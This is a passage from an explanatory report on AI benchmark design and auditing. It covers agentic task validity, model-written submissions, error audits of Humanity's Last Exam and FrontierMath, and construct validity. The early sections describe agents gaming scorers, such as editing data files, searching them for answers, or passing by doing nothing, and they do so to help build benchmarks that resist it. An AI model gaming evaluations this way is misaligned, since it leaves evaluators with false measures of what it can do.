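A reference solution proves only that one solution works. If contributors write the tests by looking at their own code, the tests may require a function name that no other programmer would choose. This is why OSWorld 2.0 had two people complete each task. The scorer can also be too lenient. In the invoice example, it should run the repaired program on a new set of invoices, so that an agent can't pass by supplying a total it found or guessed.

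*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) collects such precautions into a checklist. It requires task validity, meaning that an agent can solve a task only if it has the ability being tested. Leaving the solution in a folder the agent can open violates this condition. The checklist also requires outcome validity, meaning that the score correctly shows whether the agent solved the task, which fails if a test program misses broken code. It also covers what builders should report, including known flaws.

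Zhu and colleagues' best-known example is τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. In some of its airline tasks, the customer asks for something the rules forbid, so the agent should leave the booking database unchanged. An agent that does nothing also leaves it unchanged, and they found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks. Testing a do-nothing agent before release would have exposed this with very little effort. The builder could fix such a task by also requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused. When the researchers applied their checklist to CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit security flaws in software, they reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33%.

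Terminal-Bench automates some of these checks. An "oracle" agent runs the contributor's own solution and should pass, while a "nop" agent takes no action and should fail. Contributors also use a checklist to confirm that the tests cover everything in the instructions and nothing else, and that an agent could not easily cheat, for example by editing data files or searching them for the answer. Maintainers then review the task.

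Software can run the oracle and the empty attempt on every new version of a task, so a later edit that breaks the scorer is easy to catch. Cheating is harder to rule out, because the builder has to imagine how an agent might do it. A strong agent told to earn points by any means can help find loopholes, but its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. Even with checks like these, some Terminal-Bench tasks later needed repair.

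### Submissions written by language models

A language model can now write an item, its answer and its scoring rules in a few seconds. The Last Translation Benchmark lets contributors use models for ideas but does not accept a model's output as a submission. Zouhar and colleagues say that reviewers typically rejected model-written items because the scoring rules were too generic or missed what made the text hard to translate. They call this evidence anecdotal and give no count. Reviewers may also have failed to recognise the better model-written items, which would make these items seem worse on average than they were.

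Two of the project's experiments support the reviewers' impression. In one, models wrote their own verification rules before translating, and the average pass rate rose only from 7.2% to 12.9%. In the other, they received the human-written rules, and the rate rose to 89.8%. The models could usually follow a good rule but could seldom work out which rule a text needed. The comparison is a little unfair because many human-written rules contain part of the answer.

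In the other experiment, a model adapted 100 existing items to five new target languages, rewriting the translation and rules each time. Only 48% of the results passed the automatic checks. Human reviewers then rejected some of those, mainly because a rule no longer made sense. For example, a rule about the Hindi word for a mother's brother is irrelevant in German, which does not distinguish maternal from paternal uncles. Automatic checks were not enough to screen the model's work, even when it started from items that people had written and reviewed.

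Machine-written submissions could be especially damaging to a benchmark with a difficulty filter. Suppose 1,000 of them arrive alongside the 1,000 submissions in the worked example, and 30% of the machine-written ones have wrong keys, compared with 5% of the originals. If the filter again accepts every faulty question and a tenth of the sound ones, reviewers receive 515 questions instead of 145, and the share with wrong keys rises from 34% to 68%. The 30% is an assumption, but the example shows how a large number of careless submissions can raise the error rate and leave reviewers less time for each question.

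Organisers have a few ways to limit this. Terminal-Bench has contributors confirm on a checklist that a person wrote the instructions, and that a person wrote the solution with minimal help from a language model. Reviewers for Humanity's Last Exam could discard spam or mark a suspicious submitter's question as "unsure". The first measure depends on honest answers and the second on a reviewer's instinct, and a careful cheat could get past both. The Last Translation Benchmark also gives each newcomer a limited number of credits, which they spend whenever they run the translation systems or check their rules. The organisers grant more on request to contributors whose earlier submissions were good. This slows down anyone submitting in bulk, without requiring the organisers to determine who or what wrote each item.

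## Errors found by audits after release

Reviewers who audited Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath after release found many more faulty questions than earlier checks had suggested. Their published figures range from 18% to 42%, but each audit counted something different, so the figures can't be compared as estimates of the share of wrong answer keys.

### FutureHouse's audit of chemistry and biology questions

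FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI agents for searching scientific papers, noticed errors in Humanity's Last Exam while testing its software on the exam. It then audited the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse used both its literature-search agent, Crow, and independent specialists.

In July 2025, FutureHouse announced that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam (about 93), with a margin of error of 3.7 percentage points. According to Ríos, the literature supported about half of the answers, and about a fifth depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* describes the 29% as incorrect or misleading, which slightly overstates the finding, because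 a paper can contradict a correct answer if the paper is mistaken or studied different conditions. The margin of error does not account for any consistent bias in how the agent and the specialists read the evidence.

One disputed question is how long the contents of a single-dose ampoule, a sealed glass container of medicine, remain usable after someone opens it in a sterile environment. The answer key gives one hour, citing a chapter of the United States Pharmacopeia, which sets standards for preparing drugs. The question's writer accepted that immediate use is best practice but argued that the standard allows an hour. FutureHouse read the same chapter and concluded that the one-hour limit applies to single-dose vials, not ampoules, so the correct answer is to use the contents immediately. An independent expert agreed with FutureHouse.

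FutureHouse suspects that the mistake came from a slide in the 2019 meeting papers of California's pharmacy board. AI search tools often find the same slide and also answer "one hour". The benchmark counts that answer as correct and rejects one that follows FutureHouse's reading of the standard.

Other disputes are about the meaning of words. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gives oganesson, an artificial element of which laboratories have made only five atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson would probably be a solid, that some chemists doubt it is "noble", and that papers on the Earth's composition omit it. A defender of the key could reply that oganesson is in the same column of the periodic table as the noble gases. Clearer wording, rather than more research, would settle this.

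### Why the organisers found a lower rate

The organisers responded with their own review of biology, chemistry and health questions. Phan and colleagues report that experts disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The rate rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to flag a question, a rule they say is close to FutureHouse's method.

Counting an answer as wrong whenever any reviewer disputes it tends to exaggerate the error rate, and requiring reviewers to agree can understate it. Suppose three experts independently review each answer, and each wrongly disputes 5% of the sound ones. If one dissent is enough, they will flag 14% of the sound answers (1 − 0.95³). If two must dissent, they will flag less than 1%. But if each expert has only a 50% chance of noticing a real error, the one-dissenter rule catches 88% of the errors and the two-dissenter rule catches half.

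Phan and colleagues also argue that some questions draw on a researcher's hands-on experience, which a literature search may not confirm. This argument works better for answers that no paper supports than for answers that papers directly contradict. It also fits poorly with the claim in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that every solution is "unambiguous and easily verifiable", because most users of the exam cannot verify an answer that only people who have run a particular experiment can confirm.

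They also argue that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible of the listed options, while outside reviewers looked for a source that supported the answer on its own. This objection is fair for those questions, but about three-quarters of the exam requires an exact answer with no options.

The rule change accounts for 7 of the 11 percentage points between 18% and 29%. Differences in the questions sampled, the reviewers and the standard of evidence could easily account for the rest. The organisers' 15.4% for the whole exam is lower still, perhaps because 41% of the questions are in mathematics, where experts can more often settle a dispute by calculation. The evidence points to a serious problem in chemistry and biology, where between a sixth and a third of the answers are open to challenge, but it does not show how many of those answers are wrong.

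### HLE-Verified

In February 2026, a team at Alibaba, the Chinese company that develops the Qwen models, released a revised version of the whole exam. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separately examined each item's question, final answer and *rationale* (the writer's worked solution).

In the first stage, outside specialists judged whether each part was valid. Several leading AI models also attempted the questions eight times each, and software compared their answers with the key. Alibaba's own specialists then weighed the evidence and confirmed an item only if they had positive reason to believe that both the question and the answer were sound. Of the 2,500 items, 668 met this standard.

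In the second stage, two teams of specialists independently proposed repairs to items that seemed fixable. Each repair had to preserve what the item was meant to test. Models generated further repairs, and Alibaba's specialists chose or combined the proposals. This produced 1,143 revised items.

The remaining 689 items are uncertain, some because they depend on unstated assumptions or sources the team could not settle on, and others because experts disagreed about them. The second stage covered only mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Among the items that failed the first stage, roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the answers in engineering and the humanities were uncertain. The count of 689 therefore partly reflects the limits of the auditors' expertise, and many of these items may be sound.

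A revision could change the question, the answer or the rationale alone, so the 1,143 revised items are also not a count of wrong answers. Zhai and colleagues list 19 types of defect, ten of which concern only the rationale, including redundant steps and badly formatted symbols. A harness compares only a model's final answer with the key, so correcting the rationale has no effect on the score. Changes to a question could also be minor. In computer science, 95% of the defects in question wording involved notation, formatting or terminology.

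Zhai and colleagues measured the effect on scores by running models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. They also reported results for a "changed" group, where the team had revised the question or the answer.

| Model | All text questions, original | All text questions, revised | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
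| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

Zhai and colleagues report average overall gains of 7 to 10 points, although DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 11.5 in their table. Some gains in their text differ from the table by up to about one point, and they mention eight models in the abstract but list seven in the table. These inconsistencies are small compared with the gains.

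The scores also give a rough estimate of the size of the changed group. If a quarter of the questions change and a model gains 30 points on them, its overall score rises by 7.5 points, so dividing a model's overall gain by its gain on the changed questions gives the share that changed. That share is between 24% and 29%, and about 26% for most models. The exam has around 2,150 text questions, so the team changed the question or answer in roughly 560 of them. As a count of errors, 560 is much lower than 1,143, but it still includes harmless edits to wording and leaves out any real errors among the uncertain items.

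### FrontierMath's second version

All of Humanity's Last Exam except a private set is public, so FutureHouse and Alibaba could audit it without the organisers' permission. FrontierMath has only 12 public problems, so outsiders depend on Epoch AI to check the rest. In May 2026, after its AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, Epoch AI promised new scores after a thorough human review. It released version 2 of FrontierMath on 12 June.

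Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the number of changes. Tiers 1 to 3 are the main set, and Tier 4 contains the hardest problems.

| Part of the benchmark | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Share affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 42% |

Epoch could repair nearly all the faulty problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but it removed 7 of the 19 faulty ones in Tier 4. Research-level problems may be harder to repair, although 19 is too few to be sure.

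The final figure of 42% is higher than the third of problems that the AI-assisted review had flagged by May. The review may have found more fatal errors after that, or Epoch may have fixed less serious errors at the same time. Epoch's list of changes does not separate wrong answers from unclear wording, so 42% is the share of problems that needed attention, not the share with wrong answers.

Epoch had some warning of this before the audit. According to the wiki systems-analysis.ru, an earlier second review of 35 problems found two wrong answers, six problems with missing assumptions and two that were too easy to guess. The wrong answers make up 6% of the sample, close to Epoch's earlier estimate that one problem in 20 needed correction. If no problem had both faults, adding those with missing assumptions raises the share to 23%. The reviewers may therefore have noticed many of the weaknesses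 not counted in the low headline figure.

backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, a listing of news and posts about AI, reports that scores rose after the corrections but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar. The next step is to see why both can happen.

### How wrong answer keys affect scores

Let k be the share of questions with a wrong key, p the share of questions that a model really answers correctly, and m the share of wrong keys that happen to match the model's answers. If wrong keys are equally common among easy and hard questions, the model's expected score is

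(1 − k)p + km

A perfect solver has p = 1 and m = 0, because it never gives a wrong answer. It therefore scores 1 − k. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores only 85%. (With ambiguous wording it may do better, because it will sometimes choose the interpretation in the key.)

Wrong keys also reduce the gaps between models. The table assumes that no model matches a wrong key.

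| Share of wrong keys | Perfect solver | Model that solves 80% | Model that solves 60% | Gap between the two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 5% | 95% | 76% | 57% | 19 points |
| 15% | 85% | 68% | 51% | 17 points |
| 30% | 70% | 56% | 42% | 14 points |

Wrong answer keys lower scores more as models improve. If 15% of the keys are wrong, a model that can solve 10% of the questions loses 1.5 points, while one that can solve 60% loses 9. Errors in Humanity's Last Exam therefore had little effect on the very low scores of early 2025 but a larger effect a year later. Wrong keys can also make progress appear to stop. If a third of a benchmark's keys are wrong, scores will level off near 67% even when models can solve every question. A score well above 67% would be suspicious, because the model must be matching wrong keys, perhaps after seeing them in its training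 data.

In this simple case, errors multiply every model's score by the same factor and don't change the ranking. The ranking can change if some models match more wrong keys than others. Suppose 20% of the keys are wrong, model A solves 50% of the questions and model B solves 46%. If neither matches a wrong key, A scores 40% and B 36.8%. But if B has learned the same mistakes as the question writers and matches a fifth of the wrong keys, it gains 4 points and overtakes A with 40.8%. This might happen with questions like the ampoule one, since some search tools find the same slide that may have misled the writer.

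The ranking can also change if the errors cluster in one subject. An exam might be half mathematics and half biology, with an answer key that is correct for all the mathematics questions but wrong for 40% of the biology questions. Model A solves 50% of the mathematics and 70% of the biology, for a true average of 60%. Model B solves 66% and 50%, for a true average of 58%. The errors in the biology key reduce A's score to 46% and B's to 48%, so the weaker model scores higher.

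The rankings have been fairly stable. All seven models in HLE-Verified kept their order on the full set, except that the revision broke a tie between Claude Opus 4.5 and Qwen3-Max. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first. A ranking based on one subject or a small group of disputed questions is therefore less reliable than one based on the whole exam.

But the gaps in HLE-Verified did not widen as the formula predicts. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 narrowed slightly, from 20.5 points to 19.2. The repaired questions were unusually easy for the weaker models. Grok 4.1 solved 43% of them, compared with about 24% of the rest, assuming 26% of the questions changed.

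The exam's difficulty filter could explain this. An easy question was likely to pass the filter only if its answer key was wrong, so the faulty questions were probably easier on average. The unchanged questions also include uncertain items, and any wrong keys among those would lower the scores on them. Some repairs may also have moved the keys towards the answers that models tend to give. The published scores are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

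The repairs also affected measurements of overconfidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63% to 28%. Part of its apparent overconfidence had come from confident answers that the original keys marked wrong. Models' confidence also rose by 2 to 11 points when the team repaired a badly worded question. Low confidence might therefore help auditors find unclear questions, but it would be less useful for finding clear questions with wrong keys, because a model may answer those with complete confidence.

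### The auditors' interests and the influence of models

All three auditors had some stake in the results. FutureHouse builds literature-search agents, and a low score reflects less badly on an agent if the exam is faulty. FutureHouse also used its own agent to judge the answers and to create HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions validated by AI and people. This selection could favour similar agents, because questions that depend on unpublished laboratory knowledge are less likely to be kept. However, the organisers, who had the opposite incentive, still found disagreement of 18% to 25%, which supports FutureHouse's main conclusion.

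Members of Alibaba's Qwen team worked on HLE-Verified, and Alibaba sells models that the exam tests. The scores show no obvious favouritism, since Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points, less than GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2, Grok 4.1 or Claude Opus 4.5. Alibaba also published notes on individual changes, so other specialists can dispute those changes.

When Epoch AI corrected its own benchmark, it published an unflattering figure despite the risk to its reputation. Its announcements do not name the AI models that flagged the errors. If those models also appear in the benchmark's results, their flags helped determine which of their own failures were rechecked.

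Models are useful for finding errors because they can check hundreds of hard problems quickly, and a well-argued disagreement with the answer key gives a human reviewer something specific to verify. But an audit may then look mainly at questions where the model and the key differ, and miss those where both give the same wrong answer.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, and the answer key is wrong for 150 of them. A model correctly answers 425 of the 850 questions with correct keys and 75 of the other 150, so its true score is 50%. On another 20 of those 150, it gives the same wrong answer as the key. Its published score is 44.5%, because only the 425 correct answers and these 20 wrong ones are marked correct.

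Auditors then review every question where the model's answer differs from the key. They correct all 130 wrong keys in that group, but they also mistakenly replace 21 correct keys with the model's answer. The model now scores 425 + 75 + 20 + 21 = 541 out of 1,000, or 54.1%. The number of wrong keys has fallen from 150 to 41, but all the remaining errors favour the model, whose score has gone from 5.5 points too low to about 4 points too high. Another model that makes different mistakes would gain less from these errors.

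Some repairs are unlikely to have this problem. One answer in HLE-Verified was a formula for the size of a mathematical space, and direct calculation for small cases gave different numbers from the formula. Anyone can repeat that check without using a model.

Another repair, to a question about *speculative decoding*, is more debatable. This technique speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose the next words and a target model accept or reject them. The question was what share of proposals the target should accept in a test where the same model serves as both draft and target. The original answer was less than 100%, because draft and target use different routines on the graphics chip and rounding produces slightly different probabilities. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to exactly 100%, which follows from the theory if the probabilities are identical.

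An engineer who has run this test might prefer the original answer, while a textbook would support the new one. A model trained on textbooks and papers would probably give the new answer too. Adding "assuming exact arithmetic" to the question would make the new answer clearly correct, but would remove the practical knowledge the writer may have wanted to test.

As precautions, Zhai and colleagues told their specialists to treat models' answers as supporting evidence and did not accept agreement between models as proof. However, their instructions for the models that proposed repairs included earlier model responses alongside the original answer, so a common mistake could carry over from one model to the next.

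Auditors can have specialists solve disputed questions blind. They can also review a random sample of questions where the models agree with the key, which would show how many mistakes the models and the key still share. Using one group of models to find errors and another to measure how those errors affect scores would also help, although models from different companies often make similar mistakes.

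### Bug bounties and version numbers

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam began with a less systematic method, a *bug bounty* that invited anyone to report wrong answers and errors in the wording of questions after release. Phan and colleagues say the organisers checked every report by hand and consulted the question's writer where appropriate. According to systems-analysis.ru's *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)*, the programme ended on 21 March 2025, and the organisers finalised the public set at 2,500 questions on 3 April after removing and replacing flagged items.

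The bounty lasted about eight weeks, and FutureHouse still found many disputed answers four months after it ended. This is unsurprising, because few people can judge a specialised chemistry question, and those who can may never look at it. A bounty is also a poor way to estimate the error rate, because participants choose what to check. If readers report 100 errors, the organisers don't know whether those are nearly all the errors or a small fraction. A systematic audit of a random sample gives a much better estimate.

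Comparing two independent searches can roughly estimate how many errors remain. Suppose one group finds 60 errors and another finds 50, with 30 on both lists. The second group found half of the first group's errors, so it may have found about half of all the errors. That would put the total near 100, of which the two groups together found 80. The true total is likely higher, because both groups tend to notice the same obvious mistakes.

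If a bounty stays open, experts can report errors as they encounter them, but every accepted correction changes the benchmark, so scores from before and after it are not directly comparable. The same GPT-5.2 model scored 33.4% on the original text questions and 43.3% on the revised ones. Someone who compared the 43.3% with Gemini 3 Pro's 40.4% on the original questions would conclude that GPT-5.2 was better, although Gemini 3 Pro led on both versions.

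Adding a fixed number of points to old scores would not solve this, because the gains in HLE-Verified ranged from 7.8 to 11.5 points. The safest approach is to rerun older models on the new version. Epoch reran some notable models when it released FrontierMath's second version, and kept the first version available. But rerunning every model is expensive, and developers may have withdrawn some of the older ones.

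Organisers can avoid some of this work by saving models' answers. If only the answer key has changed, they can mark the saved answers again. They need to rerun models only on questions whose wording has changed, because a model might answer those differently. They also need to publish a version number with every score, as MTEB does, so that readers can tell which results are comparable.

Phan and colleagues have announced plans for HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version of the exam. Frequent updates would remove errors sooner but create more versions to track. Grouping corrections into a few numbered releases a year would make comparisons easier, and a public list of known faults would let readers discount disputed questions before the next release.

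## Whether the score measures the ability it names

A benchmark with correct answer keys counts right answers accurately, but its score may still measure the wrong ability. Suppose a test called "legal reasoning" has 1,000 questions about filing deadlines, all with correct keys. A model could score 95% by recalling memorized deadlines and still be unable to apply a statute to a new case.

Any kind of benchmark can fail to measure the ability it names. Poor translation can change what a question tests, for example, and the scoring method can affect which models rank highest. Open contribution makes two other causes of this problem worse, because the subjects covered depend on who responds to the call, and organisers with thousands of submissions to check need questions with short, definite answers.

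### Coverage follows who answers the call

The 41% share of mathematics in Humanity's Last Exam reflects both what the organisers wanted and which experts submitted questions that passed the filter and the reviews. The table shows how much a model's total score rises if it gains 20 percentage points in one subject and none in the others, using the subject shares in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*.

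| Subject | Share of exam | Approximate number of questions | Rise in total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 41% | 1,025 | 8.2 points |
| Biology and medicine | 11% | 275 | 2.2 points |
| Computer science and AI | 10% | 250 | 2.0 points |
| Physics | 9% | 225 | 1.8 points |
| Humanities and social science | 9% | 225 | 1.8 points |
| Other | 9% | 225 | 1.8 points |
| Chemistry | 7% | 175 | 1.4 points |
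| Engineering | 4% | 100 | 0.8 points |

A model whose total score rises from 40% to 48% may have improved by 8 points in every subject or by 20 points in mathematics alone. The mix of subjects can also determine which model ranks first. On the text questions, o3-mini beat o1 in mathematics but trailed it in the humanities. In an exam of only these two subjects, the same scores would put o1 ahead if mathematics made up less than about 24% of the questions.

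A single contributor can noticeably affect the mix of questions. According to SciTechDaily's *Don't Panic Yet* (2026), Tung Nguyen, who teaches computer science at Texas A&M University, wrote 73 of the 2,500 public questions, the second most of any contributor. The average contributor wrote two or three. Nguyen's questions carry almost three-quarters as much weight as the whole engineering section.

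Organisers could give all eight subject groups equal weight, so that a 20-point gain in any group would add 2.5 points to the total score. But each engineering question would then count about ten times as much as a mathematics question, and a few lucky answers in engineering could shift the total. Publishing a separate score for each subject avoids the choice of weights, but it does not make the questions within a subject representative, because they are still the ones that contributors happened to send.

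### Short answers and expert ability

In their preprint, Phan and colleagues called Humanity's Last Exam "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The *Nature* version drops "final", describes the benchmark as "expert-level", and shortens the exam's name to HLE throughout.

The organisers banned open-ended questions and questions of interpretation so that software could grade the answers. One chemistry question shows a known chain of reactions, and the test-taker must identify the type of each step. A working chemist also has to decide which molecule is worth making, and work out why a reaction failed when it should have succeeded according to the textbook.

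The organisers acknowledge that a high score on Humanity's Last Exam would not by itself indicate research ability or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. Scale AI's model rankings page, *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)*, carries a similar warning. Many readers will see only the exam's name and the phrase "expert-level", which suggest that a high score means more than it does.

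It is also unclear how well human experts would do. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reports that they score around 90% in their own fields, but gives no source. That figure is hard to reconcile with the organisers' estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the public answers, which would cap their score at about 85%.

FrontierMath involves a similar compromise. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model can run code while it works and must submit a short Python program that returns the answer, often a whole number. This makes grading quick and objective. But mathematicians usually have to produce a proof, and a model could find the right number by computing small cases and guessing the pattern.

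A benchmark made only of hard questions also provides little evidence of how well models answer easy ones. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The prompts come in groups of four close variants. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but got all four variants in a group right only 85.8% of the time on average.

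Most of that drop is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, and whose errors are random, will get four in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The result is still useful to anyone who needs a model to do a simple job repeatedly. It is weaker evidence about easy tasks in general, because the builders at Google chose prompts on which a failure would be surprising.

### What a review of 445 benchmarks found

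*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined how builders justify their benchmarks. The review started with 46,114 papers from leading AI and language-technology conferences. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening by a language model left 522. Twenty-nine specialists read these and kept 445. For each paper, a reviewer answered questions about the ability tested, the tasks, the scoring and the claims, and a second reviewer sorted the answers into standard categories.

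| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defines the ability it is meant to test | 78.2% |
| Uses complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Scores at least some answers by exact match | 81.3% |
| Offers evidence that the benchmark is valid | 53.4% |
| Compares models with people | 32.4% |
| Reports uncertainty or a statistical test | 16.0% |

A definition does not always settle what a benchmark measures, since 47.8% of the definitions that builders gave concerned abilities with no agreed meaning, such as "harmlessness". Builders also often used whatever questions were easy to obtain, exclusively for 12.3% of the benchmarks and alongside other methods for another 27.0%. Bean and colleagues give the example of a mathematics contest that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score is weak evidence of how well it handles larger ones. An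 open call has a similar weakness, since organisers choose from the questions people submit.

The percentages are approximate. When two people independently reviewed 46 of the papers, their agreement score averaged 0.524, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a yes-or-no question, that means giving the same answer about three-quarters of the time. The sample also ends in 2024 and excludes benchmarks that companies released without peer review. The very low figure for statistical tests is probably about right, but a difference of a few points between two practices is weak evidence that one is more common.

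### Comparing benchmarks with one another

Builders can check a benchmark's validity by comparing its ranking of models with other benchmarks' rankings of the same models. Two tests of reasoning should produce similar rankings, and each should agree less with a test of a different ability. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks on which the models' scores were too similar and four on which answer formatting distorted the rankings, then compared the other 48.

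Desai and colleagues found that model rankings on "reasoning" benchmarks agreed with rankings on "knowledge" benchmarks about as well as they agreed with rankings on other "reasoning" benchmarks. A high score on one of these reasoning tests is therefore poor evidence of a specific strength in reasoning. The result does not prove that the two abilities are the same, because stronger models tend to do better at everything and the study did not control for that effect.

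Among benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal of harmful requests, a shared scoring format predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did. Tests in which a language model grades free-form answers produced especially similar rankings.

The researchers also examined BBQ, a widely used test of social bias. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the text doesn't say. A biased model might choose John, but so might an unbiased model that reasons carelessly. BBQ's answer key is correct, but its accuracy scores ranked models more like the reasoning tests did than like the other bias tests did.

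Small teams can do this kind of check because Desai and colleagues released their data. A contest entrant could run a new benchmark on some of the same models and see which existing tests it resembles. The check is less conclusive for a new kind of ability, since there may be no sound benchmark for comparison.

### Defining the ability first

An open call usually gathers questions on a broad theme and lets contributors decide what counts as a good test of it. Google DeepMind's March 2026 framework instead starts with a list of ten abilities to test. Eight are basic: perception, generation of outputs (such as speech or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

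Google proposes to measure them in three stages:

1. Give the AI system a range of tasks for each ability. The tasks should be private, differ in format and difficulty, and isolate the ability as far as possible. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results.
2. Give the same tasks to a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. They should get the same instructions and tools as the AI system.
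3. For each ability, calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms.

The result is a profile with ten percentages. If a system outperformed 99% of people in memory but only 20% in metacognition, the profile would show the weakness, which an average could hide.

Google lists several problems with its plan. The tasks may not isolate the ability they are meant to test. If a test of memory for historical events lets the system search the web, it measures searching instead. The ten abilities also come from research on people, so they may leave out things that only machines can do. Researchers have yet to show how a weakness in any one of the ten affects practical work.

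*A Definition of AGI* (2025) also starts from a definition. It divides the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas, based on a theory of human intelligence, and adapts psychological tests to measure them. It gives each model one overall score, 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5. GPT-5 scored only 25.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, so its distance from "human level" depends heavily on the test. Combining the areas into one score also brings back the problem of how to weight them.

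### Can contest entries supply human baselines?

Turn Bench, a prize-winning entry in Google's Kaggle hackathon, had five human testers, so the percentage of them that a model outperforms can only be 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100. With 100 people, the chance error in that percentage is about 5 percentage points near the middle of the range, and with 400 it is about 2.5. Measuring accurately near the top of the range takes even more people, because a sample of 100 has only about one person above the 99th percentile.

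An entrant could pay 400 people $15 each for an hour's work, but would have to spend that $6,000 in the hope of winning a $10,000 award. Recruiting a representative group is also slower than posting a link for volunteers, who tend to be younger and more interested in technology than the average adult.

Even if every entrant recruited a good sample, the results would be hard to combine. Google's plan requires an overall score for each person on each ability, so the same people must take every task for that ability. Suppose two entrants each design a planning task and test it on different people, and a model outperforms 84% of them on each task. If people who do well on one task always do equally well on the other, the model also outperforms 84% of people on the average of the two. If the results are unrelated, fewer people do well on both, and the model outperforms about 92%. (Both figures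 assume that scores follow a bell curve.) When different people take each task, there is no way to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

Contest entries can therefore supply tasks and early trials, but not the baselines that Google describes. The organiser would do better to select the strongest tasks and then pay one representative group to complete them all.

### Native authors and translated questions

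Translation can damage a benchmark even if the original questions were sound. In *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) examined 12 benchmarks used to test models in Icelandic. Three of the researchers, who have backgrounds in both Icelandic linguistics and language technology, reviewed a random tenth of each benchmark, up to 250 items, and marked each item as valid, flawed or severely flawed.

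| Icelandic version | How it was made | Result in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | People translated and adapted it | No severely flawed items |
| ARC, version used by the company Miðeind | Machine translation, with names adapted | 55% valid, 7% severely flawed |
| ARC, version used by the EuroEval project | Machine translation | 20% valid, 37% severely flawed |
| MMLU | Machine translation | Under 10% valid |
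| HellaSwag | Machine translation | No valid items |

Some translation mistakes changed what a question tested. In Miðeind's Icelandic version of ARC, a set of American school science questions, the translation model replaced foreign names with Icelandic ones. It turned Louis Pasteur into "Louis Guðmundsson", so a question about his treatment of milk no longer gave any clue to who he was. Other questions, such as one about the causes of low rainfall in Nevada, were poor choices for an Icelandic benchmark even if translated perfectly.

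Human translators hired for a benchmark may still use translation software. Belebele is a reading test in many languages, and its creators said they used only fluent experts to translate it. But in one item of the Icelandic version, the answer options are all countries or similar places except the correct one, which is the word for the bird "turkey". Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used software.

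Benchmarks built from text by native speakers can also contain faulty items. For ScaLA, a grammar test, the builders took Icelandic sentences, mostly from parliamentary speeches, and deleted or swapped words to make them ungrammatical. Some sentences were still correct after the change. Others were interrupted by stage directions such as "Speaker rings", yet the benchmark labelled them as correct. A native speaker who read the items would have noticed both problems.

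The raters could often tell which benchmarks came from a machine, they agreed poorly on three of the 12, and the MMLU sample had only 28 items. The ratings also did not measure whether the flaws changed the ranking of models. But the gap between HellaSwag and WinoGrande is too large for these weaknesses to explain. An open call like the Last Translation Benchmark's can help by reaching native speakers.

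### How long benchmarks last

Akhtar and colleagues point out that saturating a valid benchmark is good news, because it shows that models have mastered the task. They also looked for design features that might keep a benchmark useful for longer.

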